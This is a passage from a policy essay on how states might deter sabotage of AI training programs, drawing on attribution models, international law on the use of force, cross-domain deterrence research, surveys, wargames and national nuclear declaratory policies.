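where y is the benefit of retaliating, β is the probability that the suspect is guilty given the evidence, and z is the added cost of hitting an innocent state. If that cost is four times the benefit, the defender needs to be more than 75% sure. If it is 100 times the benefit, as it might easily be for a major military strike, the defender needs to be more than 99% sure. The same evidence can therefore justify a mild response and rule out a severe one.

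A potential attacker compares its gain with how much attacking would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. The earlier calculation counted only the punishment that follows an attack, which left out the chance of being punished without attacking. A state that expects to be blamed for others' attacks anyway has less reason to hold back.

The model's central result is that when one state attacks more often, other states become less suspect. If Russia began attacking American data centers more often, the US would suspect Russia more and China less whenever it found new damage, so China could attack at less risk. Baliga and colleagues criticize the 2018 US cyber strategy because its focus on Russia and China encourages other states to attack, which in turn makes Russia and China less suspect.

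In the model, only some improvements in evidence reliably strengthen deterrence. It helps if the defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without getting worse at identifying the culprits. It also helps if the defender misses an attack that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong state. For an AI program, the result on false alarms suggests that laboratories should study their ordinary failures. A laboratory that understands these failures will raise fewer false alarms, so its government can take the remaining alarms more seriously.

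Other improvements weaken deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia can each attack Iran, which retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but when it detects an attack, its evidence is good enough to act on. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the evidence from them points to Saudi Arabia. Because evidence against Saudi Arabia is no longer reliable enough, Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, which makes the evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

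The second example involves only the US and North Korea. The US starts with imperfect evidence and retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a fragment of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the fragment is missing, American officials are more inclined to suspect a false alarm, and they retaliate only a third of the time. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter, even though the US has strictly better information than before. A government could weaken deterrence in the same way if it waits for a confession or an intercepted order before it responds to sabotage.

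Baliga and colleagues find that, in their model, giving the defender a more destructive means of retaliation never weakens deterrence and can strengthen it. Adding a milder option can weaken deterrence, because a defender in some doubt will be tempted to use it instead of one that would hurt the attacker more. They conclude that the defender can benefit from ruling out the milder response in advance.

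That result needs caution when the more destructive option is a military strike or a nuclear weapon. The model assumes that retaliation is worthwhile for a defender that is sure of the culprit, and it leaves out the risk of a wider war. Given that risk, the defender may not think its strongest weapon is worth using even against the right culprit, as in the earlier example of a conventional strike. The paper says that it cannot capture all objections to nuclear threats, including the danger of making first use seem normal.

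A defender that can commit in advance should promise, for some kinds of evidence, more retaliation than it would later want to carry out. All attackers then attack less. But the defender may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, because when there are fewer real attacks, a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a shorter article for policymakers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not. For an AI program, this would mean firm threats to retaliate for missile strikes and much looser ones for suspicious training failures.

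### A third party that wants a war

Attackers sometimes carry out false-flag operations, in which they plant evidence against somebody else. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the most attractive states to imitate are those that attack often and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is the most convincing. China's reputation for cyberattacks therefore makes it a useful state for others to imitate, and also lets China plausibly claim that it was framed when it is guilty.

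These impostors want to avoid punishment, but a more dangerous one would want the state it imitated to be punished. A country that fears both American and Chinese AI, and has no hope of competing with either, could sabotage an American training site and leave traces pointing to China. It could then delay the American program directly and provoke the US into attacking the Chinese one. The model does not cover this case, because it assumes that no attacker cares whether another suffers retaliation. A firmer American commitment to punish China would give such a country more reason to carry out the sabotage.

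A mistake of this kind happened in 1998, when the US was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Intruders who appeared to be in Abu Dhabi took data from US military networks, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it discovered that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The teenagers were not trying to start a war, but the timing made Iraq an obvious suspect, and a provocateur could choose such a moment deliberately.

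Successful provocation would still be difficult. The provocateur would have to disable a well-guarded site and deceive two intelligence services, and if discovered, it could face retaliation from both great powers. The victim can also reduce the risk of being deceived by consulting the accused state and delaying a severe response until it has checked the evidence. Delay does little harm when the damage is already done, unless a second attack is likely.

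### When sabotage is an armed attack

Even a victim that knows the culprit may not use force against it simply as punishment. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) surveys how governments apply the law on when states may resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) to cyber operations. It finds general agreement that an operation's legal status depends on its consequences, whatever the means. A cyberattack that does the same physical damage as a bomb can justify the same response.

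Most governments that have taken a position judge an attack by its "scale and effects", a test that the International Court of Justice used in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the US. Scale includes the attack's duration and the number and kind of targets, while effects are chiefly the harm done. Governments also consider how quickly and directly the harm followed, how deeply the attackers intruded and whether a military was involved, but neither the test nor these factors set a numerical threshold.

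The court treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, and most states that have addressed the question agree. The US maintains that any unlawful use of force gives the victim a right of self-defense. Schmitt and Pakkam call the American position an outlier. The disagreement matters for deterrence because the US could claim a right to respond with force to attacks that most of its allies would consider too small to justify it, and might then have to act without them.

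States also differ over whether harm that is not physical can amount to an armed attack. Ireland, Italy and Singapore accept that a serious loss of function in important infrastructure can qualify. France excludes limited or reversible losses, but it is the only state to say unambiguously that economic damage can qualify. The Netherlands notes that there is no international consensus on cyberattacks that cause no deaths or physical damage. France, Singapore and NATO say that several small attacks may count together if the same attacker carried them out as part of one campaign. A saboteur therefore cannot be sure of staying below the threshold by spreading the damage over many operations.

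A government may hire hackers or let them act on its behalf. Their attack is legally attributable to the state if they acted under its instructions, direction or control, but identifying the hackers may not prove that they did. States disagree about whether international law permits self-defense against groups whose acts can't be attributed to any state.

The saboteur might claim self-defense too. Governments generally accept a right to act against an imminent armed attack, although members of the African Union have called this controversial in the cyber context. Australia would allow a state to act at its last chance to defend itself, but only when the other side is clearly committed to attacking. A country that is training a powerful model has not normally committed to attacking anyone. Bombing its data center because of what the country might do years later would be hard to justify even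 under Australia's broad test. France expressly rejects preventive self-defense.

### Reprisals and countermeasures

Self-defense must be necessary and proportionate. Necessity means peaceful measures would not stop the attack, and proportionality limits force to what the defense requires. The response can differ in kind from the attack, so a state may answer a cyberattack with missiles if the strike meets both conditions.

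A threat to punish sabotage with force after the event faces a legal problem. If the training site is already destroyed and no further attack is coming, force cannot protect it. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations says that states must refrain from reprisals involving the use of force, and most international lawyers regard armed reprisals in peacetime as unlawful. A government that wants to retaliate with force will therefore have to argue that it is preventing another attack.

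The self-defense argument is most convincing when the targets are connected to the threat. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* judges that Israel's strikes on Iran's nuclear program, missiles and military leaders were proportionate, because they reduced the threat or Iran's ability to respond. It finds necessity harder to establish, since Israel was acting before an attack. A state that responded to sabotage by destroying the bases used to carry it out would have a better case than one that bombed an unrelated port. A saboteur also has most reason to believe a threat of this kind of retaliation, as the earlier example of missile bases showed.

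A victim of sabotage that falls short of an armed attack still has two main options. Retorsion covers unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or stopping voluntary cooperation. Countermeasures are non-forcible acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty, but that the law excuses because the other state broke the law first. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must aim to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the damage. They can be painful, but a threat to impose them purely as punishment goes beyond what these rules allow. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state can itself be liable.

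### Three cases

If a rival corrupts a training run without damaging any equipment, the company loses months of work, perhaps worth billions of dollars, but the site can run again. The loss therefore looks reversible, and few states would accept the financial damage alone as an armed attack. Even the US standard, which treats any use of force as an armed attack, requires a use of force. The victim would usually have to rely on retorsion and countermeasures. The legal position could change if the sabotage were part of a much larger campaign, or if the saboteur could foresee that the corrupted model would later cause fatal accidents.

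Destroying an empty private data center with a missile is plainly a use of force. Private ownership does not remove the protection, and Iran's own armed forces said in 2020 that the prohibition on force covers vital infrastructure in public or private hands. The US would recognize a right of self-defense. Most other states would probably do so for the loss of a major site, but under the court's test they could dispute whether a single strike without casualties was grave enough. If the site is abroad, the host country has the most direct claim and can ask the owner's government for help. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that Iran's 2026 bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain began an international armed conflict with both. That finding determines which rules govern the fighting, but not who had a right of self-defense, which the analysis does not address.

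If the strike kills the engineers on duty, the case for calling it an armed attack is much stronger. States agree that substantial harm to people can qualify, and allies would find it harder to call the incident a commercial loss. Proportionality depends on what is needed to end the threat, so the deaths would not give the victim state a right to kill the same number of people in return. A state facing more strikes might lawfully destroy the attacker's whole missile force, but even a small strike in revenge would be unlawful if the attacker had stopped and posed no further threat.

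## What changes when the reply comes in another domain

The law allows a victim to answer a cyberattack with missiles if force is necessary to end the threat, and a victim that has just lost its AI program may have little choice but to respond in another domain. But such a response is harder to interpret than a response in kind. If hackers wreck a training site and the victim closes its market to the saboteur's cars or sinks one of its ships, the saboteur has to connect the response to the attack and guess whether more is coming.

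### An old practice with a new name

Arie's *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems* traces cross-domain deterrence to "complex deterrence", which scholars developed in the 2000s for the very different conditions after the Cold War. Arie uses a definition by the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay that also includes combinations of several kinds of threat.

An obvious objection is that deterrence has always crossed domains, as in two Cold War cases that required no new theory. For decades NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks invaded Western Europe. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, as *Threading the Needle* (2025) recounts, the Kennedy administration used a naval quarantine and the threat of an airstrike and invasion against Soviet ballistic missiles. Kennedy wanted to reverse a deployment, however, rather than deter one.

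*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that classical deterrence theory paid little attention to how the characteristics of different weapons affect deterrence. A government can show some weapons to a rival without making them less effective, but others are useless once the rival knows about them. If that difference changes how well a threat works, then the domain the threat comes from matters.

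There is a similar disagreement about cyberspace. In *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Schneider (2018) describes technologists who think that covert operations, uncertain effects and the difficulty of attribution make traditional models of deterrence unusable. Political scientists reply that deterrence is about human behavior and that none of these problems is unique to computers. Their view fits a missile strike on a data center, which would pose few problems that Cold War strategists had not met. The technologists' view fits sabotage that makes a training run fail for reasons nobody can establish, a problem those strategists had much less to say about.

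### What a change of domain offers and costs

The main attraction of replying in another domain is that a state can use its strengths. Sarah Kreps and Schneider, writing for Good Authority, a political science site, point out that the US depends more on digital systems than an adversary such as North Korea does, so it could lose an exchange of cyberattacks even if its hackers were better. They add that the effects of cyberattacks are uncertain, and one expected to be devastating may do almost nothing. The US could avoid both problems by threatening a different kind of retaliation.

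A wider choice of domains also helps a victim find a reply that is both believable and painful. In the earlier example, the cyber reply was too mild and the conventional strike too hard to believe. Suppose the victim also had a trade measure that would do harm of 120 to the saboteur and 35 to the victim, including any risk of war. Retaliating is worth 40 to the victim, so the saboteur might again put the chance of it at 90%. The expected punishment would be 0.7 × 0.9 × 120, or about 76, which exceeds the expected gain of 60.

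A victim that retaliates in another domain gives up a common unit of measurement. *Threading the Needle* relates that during the Berlin crises, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned that he would answer one Western division with two, and a mobilization with a mobilization. Everyone knew what a division was and could count them. Governments have no comparable standard for weighing training runs against tariffs, or ships against computer chips.

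The threat may also be harder to understand. If the victim restricts trade six months after the attack, the saboteur may think the motive is protectionism. Cyber replies are especially poor signals. Schneider found no evidence from wargames that cyber operations signal effectively. This is partly because the target struggles to connect the operation with its effect, and partly because of "cheap talk", the problem that anyone can make a threat without giving anything up. Arie describes an argument by Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo that the target could mistake a cyber signal for something much worse. If the US attacked Russia's nuclear command system only as a warning, Russia might think the US was trying to disarm it.

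Even a reply that the saboteur understands may look more severe than the victim intended. Farrell and Glaser (2018) find that if only effects mattered, military force would often be a more effective answer to a cyberattack than another cyberattack. But they argue that states also pay attention to focal points, lines that stand out to both sides without a formal agreement. If governments see the line between hacking and bombing as a focal point, crossing it can look like escalation even when the bomb does no more damage than the hack did.

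### What a lost year is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage kills nobody, costs the victim $40 billion in equipment and $60 billion in lost business, and sets its AI program back a year. The victim wants to reply in proportion, in the everyday sense of inflicting a similar loss, not the legal sense. Four ways of measuring the loss lead to very different replies.

| Measure | What the victim lost | What would match it |
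|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 billion | Sanctions that cost the saboteur $100 billion |
| Deaths | Nobody | A reply that kills nobody |
| Military advantage | One year of progress | Setting back the saboteur's forces or AI program by a year |
| National survival | A rise from 10% to 20% in the chance of subjugation | A 10-point rise in the saboteur's own risk of destruction |

If the saboteur's economy produces $20 trillion a year, sanctions costing $100 billion would take half a percent of one year's output. A government that believed it had just escaped domination by a rival's AI would readily accept that loss. Judging the reply by deaths instead gives an even milder result. That standard allows the same sanctions, and perhaps the bombing of an empty building, but not a strike on any occupied base.

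The military value of a year lost to sabotage depends on the state of the race. A victim that had been 18 months ahead would still lead by six months, while one that had been six months ahead would now be six months behind. The victim could respond by destroying satellites or a shipyard that would take a year to replace, but it would have to guess how much military power the lost year of research would have produced. Participants in a scenario about a US-China race to AGI, from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, found that they first had to judge whether the technical claims behind each side's timeline were true. A government valuing its own lost year would face the same problem, and it would also be tempted to exaggerate the loss.

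Measuring harm by the risk to national survival permits the most severe retaliation. To raise the saboteur's risk of destruction by ten percentage points, the victim would have to start something like a war with a one-in-ten chance of turning nuclear, and it would run most of that risk itself. The saboteur could use the same measure to justify the original attack, since it may have acted out of fear for its own survival.

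None of the four measures is plainly wrong, so each government can choose the one that suits it. Before the attack, the saboteur may expect retaliation scaled to $100 billion in damage, while the victim measures the attack by its threat to national survival. After the reply, the two may disagree about whether it matched the attack, and each could keep retaliating in the belief that it was only matching the other. Suppose the victim destroys a shipyard to recover its lost military advantage, and 50 workers die. The victim considers the matter closed, but the saboteur counts 50 dead on its side and none on the other. If the saboteur then kills 50 people in return, the victim will see a second unprovoked attack.

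### Secret weapons and displayed weapons

The problem is worse if the two sides also disagree about which threats would work. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* describes how this disagreement could arise when states combine cyber and nuclear weapons.

A nuclear power loses little by showing rivals its arsenal, because even well-informed rivals cannot stop every missile, and a single one could destroy a capital city. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and allowed satellites to observe its bases, though it was secretive about almost everything else. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this openness helped keep the peace because both superpowers could roughly estimate the damage a war would do.

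Cyber weapons depend on flaws that the target does not know about. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. If a government describes a cyber weapon in enough detail to be believed, its rival learns what to repair, but a vague threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that cyber operations are more useful for winning a conflict than for threatening a rival. They allow for exceptions, such as hidden implants that the target could not remove in time, and think a general reputation for skill may discourage some attacks.

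Cross-domain deterrence can fail when a state has secretly used cyber weapons against a rival's nuclear command and control, the sensors, headquarters and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. Suppose the victim of AI sabotage threatens retaliation that would do 1,000 units of harm to the saboteur, and believes it has a 90% chance of working. The saboteur has tampered with the victim's command system and puts the chance at 10%. The victim thinks it is threatening an expected loss of 900, but the saboteur expects to lose only 100. If the saboteur would gain 300 from attacking again, it goes ahead, and the victim has to back down or carry out its threat. Both governments reasoned correctly from what they knew, but the saboteur could not correct the victim's mistake without giving away its advantage.

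Gartzke and Lindsay associate this undetected intrusion most closely with war. If the target finds the intrusion but cannot repair the damage quickly, it may back down, or it may use its weapons while it still can. If it repairs the damage, the earlier balance of power returns, but the target has learned that its rival was preparing to disarm it, and relations may deteriorate. Gartzke and Lindsay think the risk is highest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the US and North Korea, but they also consider the US and China a dangerous pair.

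A saboteur could leave nuclear command systems alone, but one that expected nuclear or conventional retaliation would have a strong motive to interfere with the forces that would deliver it. After losing a training site, the victim would search its networks for intruders, and it might find some who had been in its military systems for years. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how a crisis between the US and China could escalate after such a discovery, since preparations for a cyberattack are hard to tell from espionage. Some scholars think a state might respond to an intruder with force, while others have found little evidence of this kind of escalation. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* adds that malware could accidentally spread from conventional military systems to nuclear ones, so a state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

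### What surveys show

A saboteur trying to predict the victim's response might look at what the victim's voters would support. Kreps and Schneider tested whether Americans care how an attack is carried out, or only about the harm it does. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and had each read about an attack on American infrastructure. According to Schneider's 2018 presentation, the nine scenarios combined three means of attacking a power plant (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

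The means of attack made a clear difference. When a cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes, compared with 55% when a conventional attack did the same harm and 62% when a nuclear attack did. If the researchers divided their sample evenly, only about 120 people read each scenario, so the percentages are rough. The drop from a majority to a minority still matters for deterrence, because a saboteur might conclude that hacking a data center carries less risk of a military response than doing the same damage with a conventional attack, even if the US knew who was responsible.

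Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, or may doubt that anyone could identify the attacker. The deaths from a failed power grid would also come days later, with no visible explosion. *Responding to Uncertainty* says the reason for the difference is still unclear, because people's psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism are similar.

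Voters also have preferences about the weapon used in the reply. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans support retaliation in kind for cyberattacks. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared six types of weapon. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 American adults about US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person evaluated ten pairs of strikes. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"), which let them separate the effect of the weapon from that of the harm.

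Expected deaths mattered most to respondents. With deaths and the chance of success held constant, they liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. When choosing between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear strike with lower odds, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike. On average, though, respondents neither approved nor disapproved of cyber and conventional strikes.

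Together, the surveys suggest that American voters would most readily accept a cyber reply to cyber sabotage, but in the earlier example that reply did too little harm. A reply in a more destructive domain would hurt more but be less popular. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because none of the scenarios involved AI, and Allison and colleagues asked about strikes in an existing war rather than retaliation. Both samples came from online panels, and Allison and colleagues do not claim that theirs fully represents the US population.

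### What wargames show

Kreps and Schneider say that in crisis wargames, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any severity than to answer it with military force. Real cyber conflict has been similarly restrained. In the debate that Healey and Jervis (2020) describe, optimists noted that no cyberattack had yet warranted an armed response. Pessimists feared that states were getting closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime.

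There is little data on how cyber operations and nuclear weapons interact. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame run to produce some, with 580 players in 115 teams at sites including the Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally powerful neighbor had seized a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbor invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

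The researchers chose at random what to tell each team: that it had a cyber weapon that could cut off its neighbor's ability to launch nuclear attacks, that its neighbor had such a weapon against it, both, or neither. This let them compare the effects of having an advantage and having a weakness.

In the first scenario, no team used nuclear weapons and most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, even though they had lost territory. A saboteur could infer from this that a first attack would meet a mild response. In the second scenario, 85% of teams launched air attacks and 9% used nuclear weapons. Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21% of those without the weakness used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those with it.

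Players who knew they were vulnerable mostly became more cautious, often because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work, though some took risks with control of those weapons, such as letting lower commanders launch them or automating the launch decision. Players' confidence in their own cyber weapon was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the weapon and were not vulnerable used it, as did 92% of those that had it and were vulnerable. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyber weapon with attacks in other domains, and only four planned such attacks without it.

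These results support part of the argument in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, because a secret advantage encouraged bolder attacks. But the vulnerable teams knew about their weakness, so the game could not test Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case, in which a state does not know it is vulnerable and stands firm when it should not. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and no opposing team responded to the players' moves.

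More recent games deal more directly with AI. In another *Infinite Potential* scenario, RAND had a simulated US National Security Council respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants saw attribution as key to shaping the international response. In CSIS's 2026 cyber wargame *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS recommends further games that vary the warning time and the risk of escalation. The tabletop exercises that MIRI described involved sabotage of AI projects, but they mainly show how players behaved when both sides used covert methods. They offer little evidence about what happens when a victim answers sabotage with trade restrictions or missiles.

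A leader in a real crisis would have secret intelligence that no survey respondent has, and could try to change public opinion before acting. The leader would also face the consequences, whereas Schneider and colleagues' players finished both scenarios in about three hours. Games are more useful for learning which options people consider, and why, than for estimating how often a government would choose them. There is also little historical evidence to check the games against. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written during the Biden administration, notes that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

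### Nuclear stalemate and lesser attacks

When two rivals can each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, a threat to use them over a limited loss is hard to believe, so each may feel safer attempting limited attacks. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level may cause instability below it. The usual example is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held territory in Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. The war is weak evidence for the paradox, because it is only one case and the two countries had already fought over Kashmir before either had nuclear weapons.

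Gartzke and Lindsay think that threats to answer cyberattacks with military force are not credible against minor attacks, which are by far the most common, but may limit how destructive attacks become. Corrupting an AI training run would fall well below that limit, but a missile strike that destroyed the country's largest training site might not. A saboteur could find out where the limit was only by risking retaliation.

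The paradox assumes that both governments can keep a limited conflict from growing, while Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works only because they might fail. Using the earlier figures, a saboteur that expected no other punishment would hold back if it thought sabotage carried more than a 0.6% chance of a wider war. The fear of nuclear war therefore protects the AI program only above that level, while the nuclear stalemate protects a saboteur that sees a smaller risk.

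The stalemate would also make it safer for the victim to retaliate. The conventional strike in the earlier example was not worth making at a 2% chance of war, but it would be if fear of nuclear war made both sides careful enough to cut that chance to 0.1%. A saboteur that relies on the stalemate to keep its own attack from escalating should therefore expect the victim to rely on it when deciding whether to retaliate.

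This reasoning assumes that both sides regard the attack as limited. If the victim believes its survival as an independent state depends on its AI program, it may see the loss of that program as a reason to risk nuclear war, whatever the saboteur intended.

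## Nuclear retaliation

Only nuclear retaliation could reliably make a desperate saboteur lose more than it hopes to gain. In the earlier model, a saboteur with an expected gain of 60 would hold back if it saw at least a 0.9% chance that the victim, after identifying it, would launch a nuclear strike that inflicted a loss of 10,000. For a saboteur that expected subjugation and had ten times as much to gain, the threshold would be about 9%. The threat can therefore deter even a rival that thinks it is probably a bluff.

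A saboteur might also dismiss the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a nuclear-armed victim would be risking its own cities over a loss of computers. The victim's declaratory policy, meaning what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons, is one of the few things a saboteur can check beforehand. The published policies of the US, Russia, China, Britain and France do not name AI programs among the things their nuclear weapons protect, so any protection has to come from more general wording.

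### The wording of the 2018 review

The most relevant American wording is in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), which set out the first Trump administration's nuclear policy. Under the review, the US would consider using nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of the US, its allies and its partners. These circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the US, its allies or its partners, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their attack-warning systems.

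This wording commits the US to very little. The US would only "consider" a nuclear response, and even a significant strategic attack "could" be an extreme circumstance. The review does not define "significant" or "strategic". It lists kinds of target as examples, but says the list is incomplete and does not specify how much damage would be enough. The review also keeps "some ambiguity" about what would lead to a nuclear response, and rejects a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

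The word "infrastructure" matters most for an AI program, because in its ordinary sense it includes data centers. Nothing in the wording requires that the government own the data center or that anyone die in the attack. But highway bridges are infrastructure too, and nobody expects nuclear retaliation for an attack on one. The words "significant", "strategic" and "extreme" therefore have to set the limits, and the president would decide after the attack what they mean.

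In the review, the US also promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with their obligations. Read literally, this would rule out nuclear retaliation even if such a country destroyed every large data center in the US. However, the US reserved the right to adjust the promise as "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies" develop and spread, and tools for disabling a country's infrastructure by cyberattack would fit that phrase. The promise never covered Russia or China, which have nuclear weapons.

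### Clarification or expansion

Officials said the review changed nothing of substance. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, called the new wording a stabilizing clarification of long-standing policy (Sisk, *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack*, 2018). General Paul Selva, then the second most senior US military officer, said the Obama administration's 2010 review had contained the same idea, but "we just didn't say what we meant" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*, 2018).

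The 2010 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances. It also kept open a narrow range of cases in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack by nuclear-armed states or states that broke their non-proliferation obligations. A president could therefore have considered a nuclear response to a devastating non-nuclear attack by Russia or China under either the 2010 review or the 2018 one.

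Critics still thought the new wording mattered. In *Really?*, a response to a leaked draft, Perkovich (2018) objected to widening the role of nuclear weapons and to blurring the line between nuclear war and much less catastrophic threats. In *“WannaCry” About Trump’s Nuclear Posture Review?*, Lewis pointed out that the 2010 review had left "extreme circumstances" undefined. He argued that later officials would add scenarios to the new category until it included some that were not extreme at all. Sabotage of an AI program is the kind of scenario a later administration could add without rewriting the policy.

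Critics have the strongest case on the promise to non-nuclear states. Lewis notes that in the 2010 review the US reserved the right to adjust this promise only in response to biological weapons, whereas in the 2018 review it extended that right to a whole class of technologies. On the main wording, officials were right that the US already had the option, but stating it openly and giving examples makes it easier for a future president to invoke.

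The two sides also disagreed about cyberattacks. Lewis quotes Selva as denying that the document supported a nuclear attack "based on cyber". The leaked draft had referred to attacks on nuclear command systems "in space and cyber space", a phrase the administration removed before publication. But according to Air Force Times' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack*, the administration left unchanged another passage, which lists cyber among the non-nuclear strategic threats the US must hedge against.

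According to Defense One (2018), Selva also denied that the US wanted the new low-yield nuclear weapons, which are less powerful than most of the arsenal, in order to respond to cyberattacks. Yet in the review's summary, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that the planned additions to the arsenal, including a low-yield warhead, would expand the credible options for responding to "nuclear or non-nuclear strategic attack". A sufficiently destructive cyberattack would fit that description.

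Selva gave a more careful account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaked NPR Draft Misinterpreted on Nuclear Response to Cyber, Selva Says*. He said that a cyberattack could have "strategic consequences" if it killed many people, destroyed critical infrastructure or disrupted the nuclear deterrent or missile warning, and that the US reserved the right to respond. On this account, the policy depends on the harm an attack does, whether or not it is a cyberattack.

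### US policy in late 2026

The Biden administration's 2022 review set a goal of moving toward a "sole purpose" declaration, a statement that nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer nuclear attacks, but did not make the declaration. The Pentagon said that nuclear weapons would also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", according to TheBlaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*. This sounds more restrictive than the 2018 review's wording, but both reviews allowed for using nuclear weapons first in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*).

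The second Trump administration has not produced a formal posture review. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan one and that the declaratory policy from Trump's first term "was very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). In August, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). Two senators have requested a classified briefing on the review (Defense Daily, *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*).

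The 2018 wording is therefore still the best guide to American policy. "Unchanged" could refer to the 2018 review, which Colby praised, or to the 2022 review, the last formal one. The difference is small for an attack on an AI program, because neither review rules out a nuclear response.

The new review may change the available weapons more than it changes the stated policy. Liang reports that it will recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more short-range weapons with smaller yields. Colby argued for such options on grounds of credibility, saying that large strategic options could cause a catastrophe out of proportion to what the US was fighting about or, more plausibly, lead the president to refuse to use them. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), he wants a strategy tied to American interests that are, in specific cases, "non-existential".

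The loss of an AI program might be such a case. A threat to hit one military base with a small nuclear weapon is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country. But the saboteur might have small nuclear weapons too, and Colby himself said he feared local nuclear use in a regional war could escalate. Nobody in these reports suggested using the new options to protect data centers.

### Russia, China, Britain and France

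*Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) collects the official texts of the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

| State | Stated policy on non-nuclear attacks |
|---|---|
| Russia (2024) | May use nuclear weapons against conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or if an attack on critical infrastructure would disrupt its nuclear response |
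| China (2019, reaffirmed 2025) | Will not use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances |
| Britain (2025) | Would consider nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense, including defense of NATO allies |
| France (2025 and 2026) | May answer any state's aggression against its vital interests, whether nuclear or not |

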